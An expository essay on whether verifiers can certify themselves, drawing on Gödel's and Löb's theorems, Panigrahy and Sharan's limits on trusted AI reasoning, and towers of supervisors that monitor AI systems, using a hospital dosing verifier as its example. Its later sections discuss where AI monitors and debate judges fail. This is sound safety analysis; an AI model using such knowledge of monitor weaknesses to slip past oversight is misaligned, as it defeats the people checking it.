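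Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. If we must know this first, we need a second source to establish that the first is reliable, and a third for the second, until we run out of sources and know nothing. According to the encyclopedia, no solution is completely satisfactory. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) also presents the opposing argument that if a method is legitimate, it is hard to see why we may not use it to certify itself.

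For verifiers, we can ask the narrower question of when a self-check counts as evidence. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, suggests that an investigation can't support a conclusion if it could never have undermined it. Roxanne judges the fuel level only by her gauge, so she will conclude that the gauge matches the tank whatever it reads. Measuring the fuel with a dipstick would be different, because the result might not match the gauge.

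A verifier that accepts everything accepts itself, and Yampolskiy notes that an error in a self-checking verifier could make it wrongly certify itself. But an unsound verifier can also reject itself. For example, one with a faulty rule for loops may handle everything else properly and find a different bug in its own code. Self-acceptance can therefore be weak evidence of soundness. If all the sound verifiers of some kind accept themselves, and so do 60% of the unsound ones, self-acceptance multiplies the odds of soundness by 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

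### Gödel's second theorem

A proof of soundness would be much better than a passed test. Suppose a verifier V accepts a program when it finds a proof, in some theory T, that the program is safe. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic never proves a false safety statement, so V could prove itself sound by proving that T is consistent.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, rules this out. Write □A for "T proves A". The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the conditions. A program must be able to tell which statements are axioms of T, T must contain enough arithmetic to construct sentences that refer to themselves, and □ must obey three rules:

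1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
3. T proves that if □A, then □□A.

If T meets these conditions and is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic (the standard theory of the natural numbers) and ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory) both meet the conditions.

To apply the theorem to the hospital, let P₀ be a program that outputs 500 for every patient, and suppose T could prove "if T proves that P₀ is safe, then P₀ is safe".

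1. T proves that P₀ is unsafe, because T can reproduce a run of P₀ on input 0.
2. So T would also prove that T does *not* prove P₀ safe.
3. An inconsistent theory proves every statement. If there is a statement T doesn't prove, T is consistent, and T can follow this reasoning.
4. T would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means that T is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, V will never accept P₀, a program that gives everyone 500 mg, but T can't prove this. T can prove that no proof of under a million symbols shows P₀ to be safe, because there are only finitely many candidates and T can reproduce the check of each one, but that result doesn't cover longer proofs.

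A proof in T of T's own consistency wouldn't reassure anyone, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Reid's man will call himself honest whether he is or not, but among theories that meet Gödel's conditions, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency, so such a proof would show that T is inconsistent.

The theorem doesn't apply to some weaker theories. The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. Anyone who doubted such a theory would have equal reason to doubt its proof of its own consistency.

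### Löb's theorem

Perhaps V could trust itself one program at a time, without a general proof that T is consistent. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this doesn't help. Under the same conditions on T,

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Construct a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if □S, then A".
2. T proves □S → □A. To see this, suppose □S. By the first two rules, T also proves the equivalent sentence, so □(□S → A). By the third rule, □□S. The second rule combines these into □A.
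3. By assumption, T proves □A → A. Together with step 2, this means that T proves □S → A.
4. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. By the first rule, T proves □S. With step 3, T proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is "0 = 1". Then □A → A amounts to "T doesn't prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

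Let A be "program P is safe". T can prove "if T proves P safe, then P is safe" only if T can prove P safe. So V can establish that its verdict on P would be trustworthy only if it could have accepted P without establishing that.

This matters for a system that may replace its own verifier. Suppose the hospital allows a replacement only if the current verifier proves that the new one will never accept an unsafe program. A new verifier that searches for proofs in T can't pass, even if it is a copy of the old one. A verifier based on a sufficiently weak theory might pass, so the system could replace its verifier only with a weaker one.

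### Moving to a stronger theory

The usual way to prove T consistent is to use a stronger theory. The simplest one adds the axiom "T is consistent" to T. If T is ZFC, let ZFC⁺ be the result. ZFC⁺ proves that ZFC is consistent. But Gödel's theorem applies to ZFC⁺ too, so proving ZFC⁺ consistent takes a further theory, ZFC⁺⁺, and so on. Combining all these theories into one doesn't end the sequence, because the combined theory can't prove its own consistency either.

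Someone who believes the axioms of ZFC has no reason to object to ZFC⁺, since true axioms can't lead to a contradiction. But a proof that assumes even more than ZFC is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts ZFC. David Hilbert hoped to avoid this problem by proving strong theories consistent in a much weaker one that few people would doubt. Gödel's theorem rules this out for ZFC, because ZFC can prove anything such a weak theory proves, so it would then prove its own consistency. The consistency proof for Lean's theory has the same limitation, since it assumes a slightly strengthened set theory.

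The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem concerns what T can prove. The theorem gives no reason to think that T is inconsistent. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is evidence, though not proof, that it is consistent.

### What a verifier can prove about its own code

The bugs that people find in verifiers are usually programming errors, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a proof that the code is free of them. For a checker, the statement to prove is:

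for every file f, if the checker accepts f, then f contains a valid proof in T.

This statement concerns a program and the rules for writing proofs, so it does not establish whether T is consistent or its theorems are true. T can prove it for a well-written checker, and Candle's correctness proof includes such a statement about the machine code.

If T is consistent, this guarantees that the checker never accepts a false safety statement. We still have to assume that consistency, but thousands of people use and study T, whereas only a few may have read a new checker's code.

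A checker might also check the proof that its own code is correct, and a bug could make it accept a bad proof. But someone who tries in good faith to prove faulty code correct will usually get stuck at the fault, because the statement they need there is false. Unlike Roxanne's procedure, this attempt can therefore fail. Anyone who still worries can give the proof to a separately written checker.

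The hospital can similarly change its rule for replacing verifiers. It can require a proof that the new verifier accepts only programs the old one would accept, rather than a proof that the new one is sound. T easily proves this for an exact copy, and can also prove it for a faster version that checks the same proofs. If the first verifier was sound, all its successors are sound too.

### A program that only others can accept

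Gödel remarked in 1951 that people contradict themselves if they claim to see that certain axioms are all correct and also contain all of mathematics. If they see that the axioms are correct, they also know that the axioms are consistent, which they can't derive from the axioms. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to people who trust an AI system. They use three definitions:

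- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Accuracy is a fact about the system, while trust is an assumption people make about it. People may distrust an accurate system because nobody has shown that it is accurate, or trust an inaccurate one because their tests missed its errors. The theorem is that a system that is both accurate and trusted can't have human-level reasoning.

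Their main example is termination. Let A be a system that examines a program and answers "halts on every input", "doesn't" or "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, whose input is a pair (P, R). P is a program, and R is supposed to be a complete record of A examining P. G does the following:

1. Output 0 and stop unless R is a valid record in which A concludes that P halts on every input, and P takes such pairs as input.
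2. Otherwise, run P on (P, R), and output the word "Not" followed by P's output.

**The first lemma is that if A is accurate, G halts on every input.** Step 1 always finishes, because a record is a finite list and G only checks that each entry follows from the one before. G reaches step 2 only if A concluded that P halts on every input. Since A is accurate, P does halt on every input, so running it on (P, R) also finishes.

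**The second lemma is that if A is accurate, it never concludes that G halts on every input.** Suppose it did, and let R be the record. When G runs on (G, R), the record is valid, so G reaches step 2 and outputs "Not" followed by G's output on (G, R). That output exists by the first lemma, but it would have to equal itself with an extra "Not" in front, which is impossible.

Panigrahy and Sharan state the second lemma without the condition that A is accurate. They argue that a deterministic program can't have two different outputs for one input, but it can also have no output. If a system claims that every program halts, it claims this about G too, and G run on (G, R) then keeps restarting itself and never outputs anything. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which is only about accurate systems.

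Because the argument uses records, it also covers systems that sometimes run forever or make random choices. If a random system had any chance of accepting G, there would be a record of it accepting G, which the second lemma rules out.

We can adapt the construction to the dosing requirement. Let K be this program:

1. If the input encodes a complete record of V accepting K, output 500.
2. Otherwise output 0.

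If V accepted K, some input would encode the record of that acceptance, K would output 500 on that input, and V would have accepted an unsafe program. So if V is sound, it never accepts K, no such record exists, and K outputs 0 for every patient. Anyone who trusts V's acceptances can therefore prove in a few lines that K is safe, though V can never accept it. The earlier argument, using a program C that does the opposite of V's verdict on it, works only for verifiers that always answer.

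A version with a time limit shows that the effect doesn't depend on infinitely many inputs. Suppose a program runs A to check whether the program itself will halt within a trillion steps, then halts if A outputs "no" and runs forever otherwise. If A is accurate, the program can't halt within a trillion steps, because it would do so only after A had output "no". Someone who trusts A can see this in a minute. But if A output "no" early, the program would halt in time and make that answer false, so A has to run for almost a trillion steps or output "don't know".

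Panigrahy and Sharan also relax accuracy to a form of calibration, in which the chance that the system answers "halts" must be within 0.25 of the program's chance of halting. For any such system that always finishes, they construct a program that provably halts with at least 99% probability, but the system always abstains on it.

### How much the human proof is worth

People prove only that *if V is sound, K is safe*, and T can normally prove this too. To conclude outright that K is safe, people must also assume that V is sound. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people have an ability the verifier lacks.

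Suppose they trust a verifier that accepts everything. The same argument then convinces them that K is safe. But this verifier accepts K, and K outputs 500 on the record of that acceptance. The argument for K is exactly as good as the reasons for trusting the verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition allows trust for any reason, so a "provably correct" solution in their sense may rest on a guess that happens to be right.

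Developers could also give V the same assumption by adding the axiom "V is sound". The resulting verifier, V′, can reproduce the human argument and accept K. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that the problem recurs, because we can construct a new program, K′, that V′ cannot accept. That is true, but people can accept K′ only if they also trust V′, and developers can then add that assumption to make V″. Each verifier fails to accept some correct program, but no single correct program is missed by all of them. Each added axiom must be about the previous verifier. By Löb's theorem, a verifier with the axiom "everything I prove is true" about itself could prove anything and would accept every program.

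People have the same blind spot. Suppose a program checks the hospital's records to see whether a certain manager has ever accepted it. It outputs 500 if she has and 0 if she hasn't. If the manager never accepts an unsafe program, this one is safe, and a colleague or an AI system that trusts her can accept it. The manager can't, because her acceptance would make it unsafe. If human-level reasoning requires solving every problem that anyone else can provably solve, the manager doesn't have it either.

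The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew a stronger conclusion from Gödel's work. They argued that people can see the truth of statements that a given machine can't prove, so no machine can match the human mind. A common objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from this argument and limit their claim to systems that people trust.

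The hospital loses nothing when V rejects K. K outputs 0 for every patient, so the hospital can replace it with the one-instruction program "output 0", which V can easily accept. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results describe the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that programs which call the system that judges them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. Even then, a program would cause this problem only if its behaviour depended on the verdict in an awkward way.

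### Towers of supervisors

If a verifier can't fully verify itself, another system might verify it. Yampolskiy quotes Calude and colleagues as saying that someone then has to check the checker, someone else has to check that person, and eventually nobody is left to do the checking, though every checker could have made a mistake.

Gumbau Mezquita presents this regress as a theorem about AI systems. In his *supervisory tower*, M₁ verifies that an AI system M₀ is safe, M₂ verifies M₁, and so on. According to Theorem 8, no finite tower gives a certified guarantee that M₀ will stay safe, because no system verifies the top supervisor, and whether that supervisor will keep working correctly is undecidable. An infinite tower doesn't help, because the same question is undecidable at every level.

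The theorem assumes that every supervisor can compute anything a computer can and can also rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervisors have to be this general because a weaker one could monitor only part of the behaviour of the system below it, and that system could misbehave in the rest.

Even with this assumption, the conclusion is too strong. Undecidability rules out a single method for all supervisors, but someone may still prove that one particular supervisor will keep working.

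Gödel's theorem gives a better reason to expect a regress. Suppose each supervisor accepts whatever it can prove safe in its own theory, and the next supervisor must prove that the previous one never accepts anything unsafe. M₂ then needs a theory that proves M₁'s theory consistent, M₃ needs a theory that proves M₂'s consistent, and the assumptions grow with every level.

But a supervisor doesn't have to be as general as the system it supervises. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check the answer. Yampolskiy's list of verifiers includes programs like this, which quickly check a certificate that may have been very hard to find. A proof checker works the same way. It can check the proof without running M₀ or predicting what M₀ will do. The proof covers every input, so the argument about unseen behaviour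 doesn't apply.

Such a checker can also stay fixed while M₀ changes. Gumbau Mezquita's results don't apply to systems that have stopped changing what they compute, so a fixed checker can be at the top of the tower. He discusses proof-carrying code but counts it among the "structural sacrifices" that safety requires. The technique does restrict M₀, which may make only those changes for which somebody finds a proof, but it doesn't require a more general supervisor.

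Someone still has to check the checker. Because it is small and fixed, people can read it, prove that its code implements T and compare it with other checkers, and they don't have to repeat this work each time M₀ changes. They still rely on assumptions about T, the hardware and the specification, but new versions of M₀ don't add to them.

Yampolskiy accepts that the regress never reaches certainty, but thinks that each further check brings us closer to it. A tower may get stuck well short of certainty, however. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of being sound. An inspector in working order passes every sound verifier and a fifth of the unsound ones, while a broken inspector passes everything. Each inspector has a 90% chance of being in working order, and inspectors examine one another with the same success rates. If everyone passes, the chance that the verifier is sound is:

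| Who inspects | Chance that the verifier is sound |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% |
| One inspector | 97.0% |
| One inspector, whom a second inspects | 97.6% |
| An endless tower of inspectors | 97.6% |
| Two independent inspectors, both examining the verifier | 99.1% |

The higher levels add so little because even an inspector who is certain to be working properly misses a fifth of unsound verifiers, which limits the chance that the verifier is sound to 97.8%. A second inspector who examines the verifier directly can catch what the first one missed, so in this example adding one helps more than adding any number of inspectors who only check other inspectors.

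The regress is a much greater problem where no certificate exists. Suppose M₀ advises doctors in ordinary language and must never give harmful advice. Nobody knows how to state this requirement formally, so nobody can write a proof for a small program to check. A supervisor has to judge the advice directly, and may need as much medical knowledge as M₀ has.

Gumbau Mezquita applies his theorem to proposals for this situation, such as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker system judges. He argues that any judge weak enough for us to certify will miss violations. This rules out a general method of certifying such judges, but their verdicts may still be useful evidence. A debater may point the judge to one false step, which is much easier to assess than the whole argument. But without formal rules for what counts as a valid step, a bad one can still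 persuade the judge.

When a hospital uses an AI judge to check medical advice, adding a second AI system to supervise the judge helps only if it catches mistakes that the judge makes. If both systems learned from similar data, they may share the same misconceptions about medicine, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the advice is sound. A better check is to compare the judge's verdicts with what later happened to patients. This can reveal the judge's mistakes, but it takes time and can miss harms that nobody traces back to the advice.
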